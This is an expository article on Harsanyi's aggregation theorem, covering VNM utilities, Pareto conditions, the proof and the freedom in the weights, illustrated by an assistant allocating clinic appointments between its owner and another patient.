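# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the weights it leaves open

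## Utilities, lotteries and a first example

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics and moral philosophy about combining several people's preferences into one ranking. The economist John Harsanyi published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It applies to anyone who must choose for a group when the results depend partly on chance. Roughly, if the members and the decision-maker all have consistent preferences, and the decision-maker goes along with whatever the members agree on, then the decision-maker ranks options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi saw this as a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being. Economists and philosophers still dispute whether he was right.

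An AI assistant faces a small version of the same problem. It acts for one person, its owner, but its actions often help or hurt other people, so it needs a rule for weighing the owner's interests against theirs. The rule could count everyone equally or give the owner extra weight.

Suppose Ana has asked her assistant to find her a clinic appointment, and only one early slot remains. The assistant can book it for Ana (call this outcome x), leave it to Ben, another patient (y), or arrange two middling slots, one for each of them (z). Ana likes x best and y least. Ben likes y best and x least. Both put z in between. If z is almost as good as the early slot for both of them, it looks like an easy compromise, but if it is almost as bad as missing out, it looks like a waste of the early slot. To find out where z falls between the two, we need to know Ana's and Ben's attitudes to chance as well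 as their orderings.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A coin toss that yields x on heads and y on tails is a lottery, and so is x for certain, with probability 1. Ana and Ben agree on the odds of the coin, which matters because Harsanyi's theorem concerns risk. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that economists reserve the word "risk" for cases like roulette, where the probabilities are given, and use "uncertainty" for cases like betting on a horse race, where each person has to supply their own.

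In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions for a person's preferences over lotteries to be consistent. These are usually listed as four axioms, called the VNM axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) put in plain words in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that a person who finds lottery A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Continuity means that if one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture of them is worse. Independence means that if one lottery is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third lottery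 into both does not change which is better.

Independence is the most important condition. If Ana prefers x to z, she must also prefer a 50% chance of x to a 50% chance of z when the remaining 50% leads to y in both cases. Harsanyi used a slightly different list, taken from the economist Jacob Marschak, which has a substitution rule in place of independence. Under this rule, if two lotteries are equally good, swapping one for the other inside a larger lottery makes no difference. Harsanyi singled out the rule as decisive because it allows a person's preferences to be measured on a scale and not just ranked.

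Real people break these axioms. Harsanyi acknowledged this, citing people who love danger for its own sake. He proposed replacing a person's actual preferences, where necessary, with those the person would have with perfect information and perfect logic. These preferences satisfy the axioms, but an assistant then has to guess what Ana would want if she were better informed.

### From chances to numbers

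If a person satisfies the four axioms, we can assign each outcome a number so that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Such a numerical scale is a VNM utility.

The numbers come from asking people about gambles. We assign 1 to Ana's best outcome, x, and 0 to her worst, y. She then chooses between z for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability p and y otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and z when p is close to 0, and she is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 60%, her utility for z is 0.6. For Ben, y is best and x is worst, so we assign 1 to y and 0 to x. If he is indifferent between z and a lottery with a 70% chance of y and a 30% chance of x, his utility for z is 0.7.

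| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| x: Ana gets the early slot | 1 | 0 |
| y: Ben gets the early slot | 0 | 1 |
| z: each gets a middling slot | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Coin toss between x and y | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Why should averages be the right way to use these numbers? Take a lottery that gives a 50% chance of z and a 50% chance of y. Ana is indifferent between z and a 60% chance of x, so by independence she does not mind if someone replaces the one by the other. After the replacement she has a 60% chance of x inside a 50% chance, which is 30%, and otherwise y. The utility of the whole lottery is therefore 0.3, and that is exactly 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that the averaging has no deeper source than this: it comes from swapping equally good lotteries for each other and multiplying out the probabilities. (The argument also needs the assumption that people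 care only about the final chances, and not about how many stages the gamble has.)

The choice of 0 and 1 as anchors was arbitrary. If u is a VNM utility for Ana, then so is

u′ = a·u + b, with a any positive number and b any number at all.

Replacing u by u′ is a rescaling, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. With a = 50 and b = 10, Ana's utilities become 60 for x, 10 for y and 40 for z. The utility of z is still six-tenths of the way from that of y to that of x. The ranking of lotteries also stays the same, because the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b.

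Once two anchors have their numbers, Ana's preferences over lotteries determine every other number on the scale. Squaring her utilities, for instance, gives 1, 0 and 0.36, which keeps the outcomes in the right order. But the coin toss between x and y would then have an expected value of 0.5, higher than the 0.36 for z, which would mean that Ana prefers the toss. She actually prefers z, which matches the original utilities of 0.6 for z and 0.5 for the toss.

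We can compare differences in utility for one person. Ana's step from y up to z is one and a half times as large as her step from z up to x (0.6 against 0.4), and this remains true under any rescaling. But Ben's 0.7 and Ana's 0.6 don't show that z is better for Ben than for Ana, because we could multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, or by a tenth, without changing any of his preferences. Harsanyi made the same point about people with identical tastes, who can rank every lottery alike and still have different levels of utility, since their preferences leave the zero and the unit of each scale open. A judgement that Ana's gain is larger than, equal to or smaller than Ben's loss is an interpersonal comparison, and preferences over lotteries are not enough to make one.

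### What the assistant owes to agreement

So far Ana and Ben have preferences, and the assistant has none. The assistant needs its own ranking to choose for both of them. Harsanyi used "social preference" to mean a particular individual's judgement about what is good for everyone concerned, and an assistant can take that individual's place. The literature attributes this ranking to "society" or a "moral observer", but these terms need not refer to a parliament or a planner.

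A principle named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto connects the assistant's ranking to Ana's and Ben's. It requires the ranking to respect what people agree on, and it has several versions, some stronger than others.

Pareto indifference requires the social decision-maker to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Suppose one clinic offers to toss a coin and give early slots to both Ana and Ben on heads, and to neither on tails. Another clinic has a single early slot, which goes to Ana on heads and to Ben on tails. If Ana and Ben each care only about their own appointment, both are indifferent between the clinics, because each has a 50% chance of an early slot at either one. The assistant must then be indifferent too. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk base their account of the theorem on a similar comparison, with fruit instead of appointments. The condition is stronger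 than it looks, since someone who cares whether Ana and Ben end up equally well served could reasonably prefer the first clinic.

Weak Pareto is the condition that if everyone strictly prefers one lottery to another, so does the social decision-maker. For example, if the assistant could also let all the slots lapse, and Ana and Ben both strictly prefer z to that, it must rank z above letting them lapse.

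Under strong Pareto, a lottery is socially at least as good as an alternative if nobody strictly prefers the alternative, and it is better if at least one person also strictly prefers the lottery. Suppose a receptionist can move Ben's middling slot an hour forward, which Ben would like, while Ana's slot stays where it is. Weak Pareto does not apply, because Ana has no strict preference, but strong Pareto requires the assistant to favour the change.

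Strong Pareto implies both Pareto indifference and weak Pareto. The difference matters for an assistant with an owner. Imagine one that copies Ana's preferences and ignores Ben's. It satisfies Pareto indifference, since it is indifferent whenever Ana is, and so whenever both people are. It satisfies weak Pareto, since it prefers whatever Ana prefers, and so whatever both strictly prefer. It fails strong Pareto over the receptionist's offer, because Ana is indifferent and Ben's preference gives it no reason to accept. Pareto indifference alone permits even worse behaviour. An assistant that ranked lotteries in the reverse of Ana's order would satisfy it, since it would still be indifferent whenever she was.

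The only Pareto condition in Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is Pareto indifference, which allows a person's utility to have a negative weight. Harsanyi noted that formally ruling this out requires one more postulate. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, describe the usual fix, which is to strengthen the condition to strong Pareto so that every person's utility has a positive weight.

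### Why a coin toss matters

These conditions allow the assistant to adopt any of the six possible orders of the clinic's three sure outcomes, x, y and z, because Ana and Ben disagree about every pair. Ana prefers x to both y and z, Ben prefers both y and z to x, and they have opposite preferences between y and z.

Ana and Ben do agree on some choices involving lotteries. The coin toss between x and y is worth 0.5 to each of them, while z is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben. Both strictly prefer z, so under weak Pareto the assistant must rank z above the toss. A lottery that yields x with probability p, and y otherwise, is worth p to Ana and 1 − p to Ben, so the same ranking holds whenever p is strictly between 0.3 and 0.6.

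This agreement about gambles also restricts how the assistant may rank the sure outcomes, provided that the assistant satisfies the VNM axioms. Suppose it ranked both x and y at least as high as z. By independence, it would then rank a coin toss between x and y at least as high as a coin toss between z and z, which is just z. But it has to rank z above the toss between x and y. So it must rank z above at least one of x and y, which rules out the two orders that put z last without any comparison of Ana's gain with Ben's loss. Four of the six orders remain, including Ana's and Ben's.

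### Harsanyi's two papers

Harsanyi was born in Budapest in 1920 and took a doctorate there after escaping deportation to a concentration camp in 1944. He fled communist Hungary in 1950 and reached Australia, where he worked in a factory by day and studied economics in the evenings. He shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for work on game theory, but his papers on ethics came first. According to Mongin and Pivato, a short note he published in 1953 sketches in a few lines what economists now call the impartial observer theorem. An observer judges a society as if he had an equal chance of being any of its members, with that member's circumstances and tastes. If he follows the VNM axioms, he ranks societies by their average utility. Harsanyi's 1955 paper returned to this idea and added the aggregation theorem, which doesn't require anyone to imagine not knowing their place in society. He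 claimed that consistent preferences and Pareto indifference are enough to give a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Both papers went against the economics of their day. Classical work on social welfare ignored chance, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, the most famous result on combining preferences, is most naturally read as being about options with certain outcomes. The prevailing view of social welfare came from the economist Abram Bergson. As Harsanyi summarised it, social welfare could be any mathematical function of individual utilities, as long as it rose when someone gained and nobody lost. Harsanyi thought that taking risk into account narrowed the choice to a sum. He was also more willing than many of his colleagues to compare one person's utility with another's. In *The Homeless Observer*, Fontaine (2010) traces this early work to an approach centred on empathetic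 understanding, which Harsanyi moved away from as he took up game theory.

Harsanyi believed he had given the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick a modern foundation. From 1969 onwards, the economist Amartya Sen objected that a sum of VNM utilities need not be a sum of anything a utilitarian cares about. Mongin and Pivato distinguish this objection from the older moral complaints against utilitarianism itself.

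## The theorem and its proof

Sen's objection and the older moral complaints against utilitarianism are about whether Harsanyi's premises are reasonable and what his conclusion means, not about his mathematics. Both questions are easier to judge with the theorem's exact statement and proof at hand.

### The premises and the conclusion

In Harsanyi's setup, n individuals and one social decision-maker rank the same set of lotteries. Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, so the individuals have VNM utilities u1, …, un. He assumed that the social preference satisfies the same axioms, so it has a VNM utility W. He also assumed Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the social decision-maker.

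Everyone also has to attach the same probabilities to a lottery's outcomes, as Ana and Ben do with the coin.

Given these premises, there are fixed numbers w1, …, wn and c such that, for every lottery L,

W(L) = w1·u1(L) + w2·u2(L) + … + wn·un(L) + c.

Weymark (1994), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles*, calls this Harsanyi's Aggregation Equation. The number w1 is the weight on u1, and so on for the others. The constant c only moves the zero of W and never affects a choice. The equation also holds for any VNM utilities we start from. If we double all of Ana's utilities, we halve her weight, and nothing else changes.

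Harsanyi's premises rule out every way of combining utilities except a weighted sum, which is surprising because none of them mentions addition. The VNM axioms require only that each ranking be consistent by itself. Pareto indifference, the one link between the rankings, applies only when everyone is indifferent between two options.

### The proof, with the clinic alongside

The clinic example needs a fourth outcome. With only x, y and z, no two different lotteries give Ana and Ben the same pair of expected utilities, so Pareto indifference imposes no constraint. Suppose the assistant can also let every slot lapse (outcome e, for "empty"). If Ana and Ben each care only about their own appointment, e has utility 0 for both.

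We first replace each lottery with its utility vector, the list of everyone's expected utilities from it, with Ana's first. The vector for e is (0, 0), for x it is (1, 0), for y it is (0, 1), and for z it is (0.6, 0.7). These are the corners of a four-sided figure on a graph with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. The lotteries over the four outcomes fill in the figure. For example, the coin toss between x and y is at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between x and y.

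A set of points is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The set of utility vectors is always convex. For any lotteries L and M, we can form a lottery that yields L with probability λ and M otherwise. Each person's expected utility from this lottery is λ times their utility for L plus (1 − λ) times their utility for M. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the lottery's utility vector moves in a straight line from M's to L's.

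Next, Pareto indifference implies that W depends only on the utility vector. If two lotteries have the same vector, every individual is indifferent between them, so the social decision-maker is too, and W has the same value for both. We can therefore write W(L) as F(v), where v is the vector of L and F is some function.

Suppose the assistant tosses a coin, arranging z on heads and letting all the slots lapse on tails. Ana's expected utility is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.35. A lottery with a 30% chance of x, a 35% chance of y and a 35% chance of e gives them the same expected utilities. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between the coin toss and the lottery, so the assistant has to be indifferent as well. Economists call this reliance on people's utilities alone welfarism, and d'Aspremont and Mongin argue that Harsanyi's theorem is best understood as a result about it.

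The social VNM axioms now tell us something about F. Since W is a VNM utility, its value for a wheel that yields L with probability λ and M otherwise is λ·W(L) + (1 − λ)·W(M). In terms of vectors, this means

F(λ·a + (1 − λ)·b) = λ·F(a) + (1 − λ)·F(b)

for any vectors a and b in the set. F respects mixtures, in other words. If we set W(e) at 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5·W(z) to the assistant, and the other lottery is worth 0.3·W(x) + 0.35·W(y). These have to be equal. Doubling both sides gives

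W(z) = 0.6·W(x) + 0.7·W(y).

This is Harsanyi's equation for outcome z. The multipliers 0.6 and 0.7 are Ana's and Ben's utilities for z, and W(x) and W(y) are the weights on those utilities. The assistant can choose any values for W(x) and W(y), but those values then determine W(z).

It remains to show that a function that respects mixtures on a convex set is always affine, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. Choose some reference vectors from the set, so that we can write every other vector in it in exactly one way as a combination of them, with coefficients that add up to 1. In the clinic, e, x and y will do. Any vector (a, b) is a times the vector of x, plus b times the vector of y, plus (1 − a − b) times the vector of e. When the coefficients are all zero or more, they are just the probabilities of a lottery, and F respects mixtures, so

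F(a, b) = a·F(x) + b·F(y) + (1 − a − b)·F(e).

Some coefficients can be negative, though. The vector of z is 0.6 of x plus 0.7 of y minus 0.3 of e, and no lottery has a probability of −0.3. Moving the negative term across gives z plus 0.3 of e equals 0.6 of x plus 0.7 of y. The coefficients on each side add up to 1.3, so dividing by 1.3 turns both sides into lotteries with the same vector. F has the same value for both and respects mixtures, so the formula holds for z as well. This works for any number of people, outcomes and reference vectors. Collecting the terms in a and b completes the proof: F(a, b) = w1·a + w2·b + c, where w1 is F(x) − F(e), w2 is F(y) − F(e) and c is F(e).

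The last line also shows that Ana's weight is the change in W when she goes from 0 to 1 on her scale and Ben stays where he is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the same interpretation without geometry. They build the social scale the same way as an individual's, by swapping equally good lotteries for one another, and each person's weight is the social value of giving that person their best outcome and the other their worst.

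In the clinic, the weights determine whether the assistant books the early slot for Ana or arranges z. It prefers z if 0.6·w1 + 0.7·w2 is more than w1, so Ana's weight must be less than 1.75 times Ben's on these 0-to-1 scales.

### The gap in Harsanyi's own proof

According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, Harsanyi implicitly assumed in his 1955 argument that for every individual there is some pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that individual is not. This condition is called Independent Prospects in the literature. It holds for Ana and Ben, since moving from e to y affects only Ben. Suppose we add Carla, Ben's wife, who wants exactly what Ben wants, to the same degree. Whenever Ben is indifferent between two lotteries, Carla is too, so Independent Prospects fails.

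Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the theorem holds without Harsanyi's extra assumption, and Border published a short geometric proof in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985). The proof above also works with Carla included. Each vector now has three entries, and the last two are always equal, but e, x and y still serve as reference vectors. The weights are no longer unique, however, because we can split Ben and Carla's total weight between them in any way without changing the ranking.

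Many more proofs followed, enough that Mongin (1994) referred readers to a survey of them that he and Thierry Coulhon had published in 1989, which included a quick proof of their own. Peter Fishburn's 1984 version covers very general sets of options. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, isolated the part of the VNM assumptions that the theorem relies on. They assume only that the vectors listing W together with everyone's utilities form a convex set, so the options need not be lotteries.

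*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a proof inspired by Peter Hammond's simpler proof of 1992. Hänni approaches the result from the opposite direction, asking what would happen if the social decision-maker cared about something that no individual cared about. With finitely many outcomes, each utility function is a list of numbers, one per outcome. We can split the social list into a weighted sum of the individuals' lists plus a constant list, and a leftover part at right angles to all of these lists. If the leftover part is not zero, shifting the probabilities slightly in its direction raises W without changing anyone's expected utility, which Pareto indifference forbids.

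Suppose the assistant assigns 0 to e, 1 to x, 1 to y and 1.5 to z. Ana's and Ben's utilities for z add up to only 1.3, so the assistant has added a bonus of 0.2 for serving both patients. Each outcome starts with a 25% chance, and the chances then change to 28% for e, 19% for x, 18% for y and 35% for z. Ana's expected utility stays at 0.40 and Ben's stays at 0.425. The assistant's rises from 0.875 to 0.895, so it prefers a change that both patients are indifferent to.

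With a departure this small, the assistant stays close to a weighted sum. Suppose everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets the decision-maker rate the first lottery worse, but by no more than some amount ε. He proves that some weighted sum is then within ε/2 of W for every lottery. For the assistant with the bonus, ε is about 0.15. Giving Ana and Ben a weight of about 1.15 each, with a constant of about −0.08, reproduces its utilities to within 0.08. These amounts are on the assistant's own scale, so doubling W would double them.

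### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference alone allows zero and negative weights, and the usual fix is to strengthen it to strong Pareto. An intermediate condition, which Pivato calls semistrong Pareto in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, requires that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the social decision-maker does too. The table shows what each condition implies when added to the VNM premises.

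| Condition on the social preference | What it guarantees about the weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | They exist, but may have any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | We can choose them all to be zero or more |
| Weak Pareto, if everyone strictly prefers some lottery to some other | We can choose them all to be zero or more, with at least one above zero |
| Strong Pareto | We can choose them all to be above zero |

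The table refers to choosing the weights because of people like Carla, who shares Ben's preferences. If the assistant respects those preferences, weights of 0.5 each describe its ranking, and so do weights of 2 for Ben and −1 for Carla. Strong Pareto guarantees that a description with positive weights exists, but it does not make the second description false.

The case of Ana and Ben shows where the signs of the weights come from. Going from e to y benefits Ben and leaves Ana at 0, so under strong Pareto the assistant must prefer y. Ben's weight is W(y) − W(e), so it is positive. Weak Pareto does not apply to this pair, since Ana has no strict preference. But both patients strictly prefer a lottery with a 1% chance of x and a 99% chance of y to e, so weak Pareto requires 0.01·w1 + 0.99·w2 to be above zero. The same holds for any positive chance of x, however small. If w2 were negative, a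 small enough chance of x would make the total negative, so w2 is at least zero, and by the same reasoning so is w1. The weights cannot both be zero, because the assistant would then be indifferent between z and letting all the slots lapse, and both patients strictly prefer z. Weak Pareto still allows Ben a weight of zero, which is the weight he gets from the assistant that copies Ana.

John Weymark published the result for weak Pareto in 1993, for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. He assumed that the individuals and the social decision-maker all satisfy the VNM axioms, that the social preference satisfies weak Pareto, and that there is at least one pair of lotteries that everyone strictly ranks the same way, a condition De Meyer and Mongin call minimum agreement. Under these assumptions, W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, with nonnegative weights, at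 least one of them positive. De Meyer and Mongin reached the same conclusion without restricting the outcomes to a finite set.

Weymark does not assume Pareto indifference, because weak Pareto and minimum agreement together imply it. Suppose that Ana and Ben are both indifferent between L and M, but the assistant prefers M. If we mix a small chance of z into L and the same chance of e into M, both patients strictly prefer the mixture with L, so the assistant must prefer it too. But if that chance is small enough, the assistant's preference for M outweighs the difference between z and e, so it prefers the mixture with M. This is a contradiction, so the assistant cannot prefer M to L.

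This argument requires minimum agreement, and De Meyer and Mongin give two counterexamples in which it fails. One can be adapted to the clinic. Suppose that the only options are an early slot for Ana or an early slot for Ben, at either of two clinics that the patients find equally good. Whatever one patient gains, the other loses, so no lottery is strictly better for both, and weak Pareto never applies. An assistant could then ignore the patients and choose whatever sends the most business to its favourite clinic. In the other counterexample, Pareto indifference also holds, but one person is indifferent between all the options. If that person is Ben, weak Pareto again never applies, and the assistant can reverse Ana's ranking. Any weights that describe the assistant's ranking must then give Ana a negative weight.

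### A rule that protects whoever does worse

Now suppose an assistant tries to protect whichever patient comes off worse by ranking each lottery by the lower of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities on their 0-to-1 scales. This requires the two scales to be comparable, so suppose Ana and Ben have agreed that they are. The rule is not a weighted sum, so it must break at least one of the premises.

The rule satisfies Pareto indifference, because the lower of two numbers depends only on the two numbers. The ranking is also complete, transitive and continuous, but it fails independence. The rule scores both x and y at 0, because Ben gets nothing from x and Ana gets nothing from y, so the assistant is indifferent between them. By independence, it should also be indifferent between x and a coin toss between x and y, since the toss only replaces half of x with something equally good. But the toss gives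 each patient 0.5, so the rule ranks it above both x and y. A ranking that satisfies the VNM axioms never puts a mixture above everything that goes into it, yet with all four outcomes available, the assistant's favourite lottery is a 1 in 11 chance of x and a 10 in 11 chance of z. Each patient gets about 0.64 from this lottery, while z alone gives Ana only 0.6.

A small change to the rule makes it violate a different premise. Suppose the assistant takes the lower of the two utilities in each final outcome and averages these over the chances. It then gives 0.6 to z and 0 to e, x and y. This is a VNM utility, so independence holds. But a coin toss between z and e now scores 0.3, while the lottery from the proof with a 30% chance of x, a 35% chance of y and a 35% chance of e scores 0. Ana and Ben are indifferent between the two and the assistant is not, so it violates Pareto indifference. Someone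 who wants to protect the worse-off patient therefore has to choose whether to compare the patients' utilities before or after the coin lands, and each choice violates a different premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

### A different result about weighted sums

People sometimes confuse Harsanyi's theorem with another theorem that also connects Pareto conditions with weighted sums. The other theorem concerns a single choice from one set of options. A choice is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. If the available utility vectors form a convex set, every Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum of utilities over that set, where the weights are nonnegative and not all zero.

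No available vector is better for everyone than the chosen one, so the set of available vectors doesn't overlap the set of vectors that would be better for everyone. Both sets are convex, so we can draw a straight line between them that passes through the chosen vector. The slope of this line gives the weights. With more than two people, the line becomes a flat surface called a supporting hyperplane, which gives the result its name.

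Convexity is essential here. Suppose that z were worth only 0.4 to each patient and that the assistant had to pick x, y or z without using lotteries. Then z would be Pareto-optimal, since moving to x hurts Ben and moving to y hurts Ana, but it would not maximize any weighted sum. One patient must have at least half of the total weight, so giving that patient the early slot yields at least 0.5 times the total weight, while z yields only 0.4 times the total weight.

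This result requires no consistency between one choice and the next, so the weights may change whenever the options do. For example, with z back at its original values, the assistant that maximises the lower expected utility chooses the wheel between x and z, which maximises a weighted sum in which Ana's weight is 1.75 times Ben's. If z is no longer available, the assistant chooses the coin toss between x and y, which maximises a weighted sum only if the weights are equal. With weights of 1.75 to 1, giving Ana the early slot outright would have maximised the sum instead, and with equal weights, choosing z for certain would have maximised it when z was available. No single pair of weights therefore accounts for both choices, although each choice is Pareto-optimal.

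The same is true of some well-known rules for dividing the gains from a bargain. The Nash bargaining solution picks the option with the highest product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that neither this rule nor the main alternative, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, amounts to choosing the best option under a social preference that satisfies the VNM axioms. Both rules can always pick a Pareto-optimal option without fixed weights.

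Harsanyi's theorem gives the same weights for every set of lotteries, because it assumes a single social ranking that does not depend on which lotteries are available. An assistant with such a ranking can use its weights to decide what to do. If we know only that each of its choices is Pareto-optimal, we have to find the choice first and then infer the weights from it, so the weights cannot guide the choice.

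## Why the theorem does not fix the weights

An assistant that satisfies Harsanyi's premises has a single ranking and weights that describe it. But the premises do not determine which ranking it should have, so people often say that the theorem leaves the weights free. This can mean four things. First, the weights express a real choice about whose interests prevail. Second, a weight has no meaning apart from the scale of the utility it multiplies. Third, different sets of weights sometimes describe the same ranking. Fourth, the theorem allows the weights to change when someone's preferences change.

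### A choice between Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that their 0-to-1 scales are comparable, so that going from 0 to 1 is an equally large gain for each of them. We can then describe the assistant by its owner weight w, which is Ana's weight divided by Ben's. If we set Ben's weight at 1, the assistant's utility is w for x (the early slot for Ana), 1 for y (the early slot for Ben) and 0.6w + 0.7 for z (a middling slot each).

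The assistant prefers z to y if 0.6w + 0.7 is more than 1, which means w is above 0.5. It prefers z to x if w is below 1.75, and x to y if w is above 1.

| Owner weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | y, z, x |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | z, y, x |
| Between 1 and 1.75 | z, x, y |
| Above 1.75 | x, z, y |

The break-even weights of 0.5 and 1.75 are each the size of Ben's change in utility divided by the size of Ana's. Going from x to z lowers Ana's utility by 0.4 and raises Ben's by 0.7, and 0.7 divided by 0.4 is 1.75. Going from y to z lowers Ben's utility by 0.3 and raises Ana's by 0.6, and 0.3 divided by 0.6 is 0.5.

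Every assistant in the table satisfies the VNM axioms and strong Pareto, as long as w is above zero. Their four rankings are the only ones left after we ruled out putting z last. So the theorem narrows the possible rankings of the three sure outcomes no further than Ana's and Ben's agreement about gambles already did.

The exact weight matters more when chance is involved. Assistants with owner weights of 0.6 and 0.9 both rank z first, y second and x third. Suppose each must choose between y for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of z and a 10% chance that all the slots lapse (outcome e). The first assistant values z at 1.06 and the lottery at about 0.95, so it chooses y. The second values z at 1.24 and the lottery at about 1.12, so it chooses the lottery.

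We can therefore measure an assistant's weights the way we measured Ana's utilities, by offering it gambles. An assistant with an owner weight of 1.75 is indifferent between y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability 4/7 (about 57%) and e otherwise. If its owner weight were 1, it would give up y only if it were certain to get x.

Readers who come to the theorem for a defence of utilitarianism usually want an owner weight of exactly 1. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) contrasts the utilitarian criterion, which is the plain average of everyone's utilities, with the theorem, which provides only that some nonnegative weights exist. An assistant can therefore give its owner three times the weight of anyone else without breaking any of Harsanyi's premises. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015)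 defend Harsanyi against Sen but concede that, from a utilitarian point of view, it is a weakness that the weights may be unequal. They add that some writers defend weighted utilitarianism in its own right.

### No weight without a scale

So far we have assumed that the two scales are comparable, but we cannot establish this from Ana's and Ben's preferences alone. Suppose we multiply all of Ben's utilities by 10, so that he has 0 for x, 10 for y and 7 for z.

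| Outcome | Sum on the original scales | Sum after multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 | Same, with a weight of 0.1 for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| z | 1.3 | 7.6 | 1.3 |

An assistant that adds up the utilities without weighting them chose z before and now chooses y, although nobody's preferences have changed. To get the old ranking back, we have to give Ben a weight of 0.1.

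We can describe any assistant with positive weights as giving everyone equal weight if we choose the scales to suit. For example, an assistant with an owner weight of 3 on the original scales books the early slot for Ana. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 3, they become 3 for x, 0 for y and 1.8 for z. The assistant now maximises an unweighted sum, which is 3 for x, 1 for y and 2.5 for z, so it still books the slot for Ana. We therefore can't infer anything about how an assistant behaves from "equal weights" until we have settled on a common scale.

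For this reason, Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, objects to rescaling each person's utility until the weights are equal, a common way of getting from Harsanyi's weighted sum to the utilitarian one. Mongin argues that this is legitimate only if there is an axiom that such separate rescalings make no difference to the social ranking, and that Harsanyi's framework cannot express such an axiom.

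In practice, this makes it hard to check whether an assistant favours its owner. Suppose an assistant is indifferent between y for certain and a 57% chance of x, with e otherwise. It may count both patients equally and believe that Ana, who is in more pain, needs the slot 1.75 times as much as Ben does. Or it may believe that they need it equally and favour Ana because she is its owner. Its choices between lotteries are the same in both cases. From those choices we can infer only Ana's weight multiplied by the size of her gain, so we need a separate judgement about the size of her gain to work out her weight.

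Mongin discusses an argument by the philosopher John Broome that the theorem itself presupposes that we can compare Ana's gains with Ben's. The assistant's ranking has to be complete, so the assistant must rank x against y, which requires weighing Ana's loss against Ben's gain. On Broome's account, the premises assume only that comparing people is possible, and the theorem adds that the comparison must take the form of a weighted sum. Mongin agrees that the premises contain some such assumption but doubts that it comes from completeness alone, because an assistant that ranked only some of these pairs would also be comparing people.

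*Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) defends the opposite view, which was also Harsanyi's. It treats the weights as constants with a dimension, like a price per kilo, rather than pure numbers. A shopper can add up a bill for flour at 3 euros a kilo and milk at 3 euros a litre without believing that a kilo of flour is as much as a litre of milk. Similarly, an assistant could convert Ana's and Ben's utilities into social value at two different rates without holding that either patient gains more. This seems right about the weighted sum, but it makes two equal weights no more significant than the two 3s on the bill. Someone who wants to count everyone equally therefore still needs a common scale.

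### Several sets of weights for one ranking

Even on agreed scales, an assistant's ranking may fail to determine its weights. Suppose that the clinic can offer only x or y. Any lottery then gives Ben a utility of 1 minus Ana's. If we write a for Ana's utility, the assistant's utility is

w1·a + w2·(1 − a) = (w1 − w2)·a + w2.

The last term is the same for every lottery, so the ranking depends only on whether w1 − w2 is positive, negative or zero. An assistant with an owner weight of 1.01 behaves exactly like one with an owner weight of a million, since both always prefer the lottery with the higher chance of x. Strong Pareto doesn't help, because whatever one patient gains the other loses.

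This does no harm as long as x and y are the only outcomes. But if z becomes available, the first assistant switches to it, while the second keeps booking the early slot for Ana. When the owner can gain only at someone else's expense, an assistant's choice shows which side it favors but not how strongly.

The ambiguity disappears under Independent Prospects, the condition that for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Ana and Ben meet this condition once e is available, but it can hold even if every sure outcome affects both patients. Suppose the outcomes are x, y and z. A lottery with a 30% chance of x and a 70% chance of y gives Ben 0.7, the same as z, but gives Ana 0.3 instead of 0.6. The assistant's utility for z is therefore 0.3·w1 higher than its utility for this lottery. A lottery with a 60% chance of x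 and a 40% chance of y gives Ana 0.6, the same as z, but gives Ben 0.4 instead of 0.7, so the assistant's utility for z is 0.3·w2 higher. Dividing the first difference by the second gives w1/w2, the owner weight.

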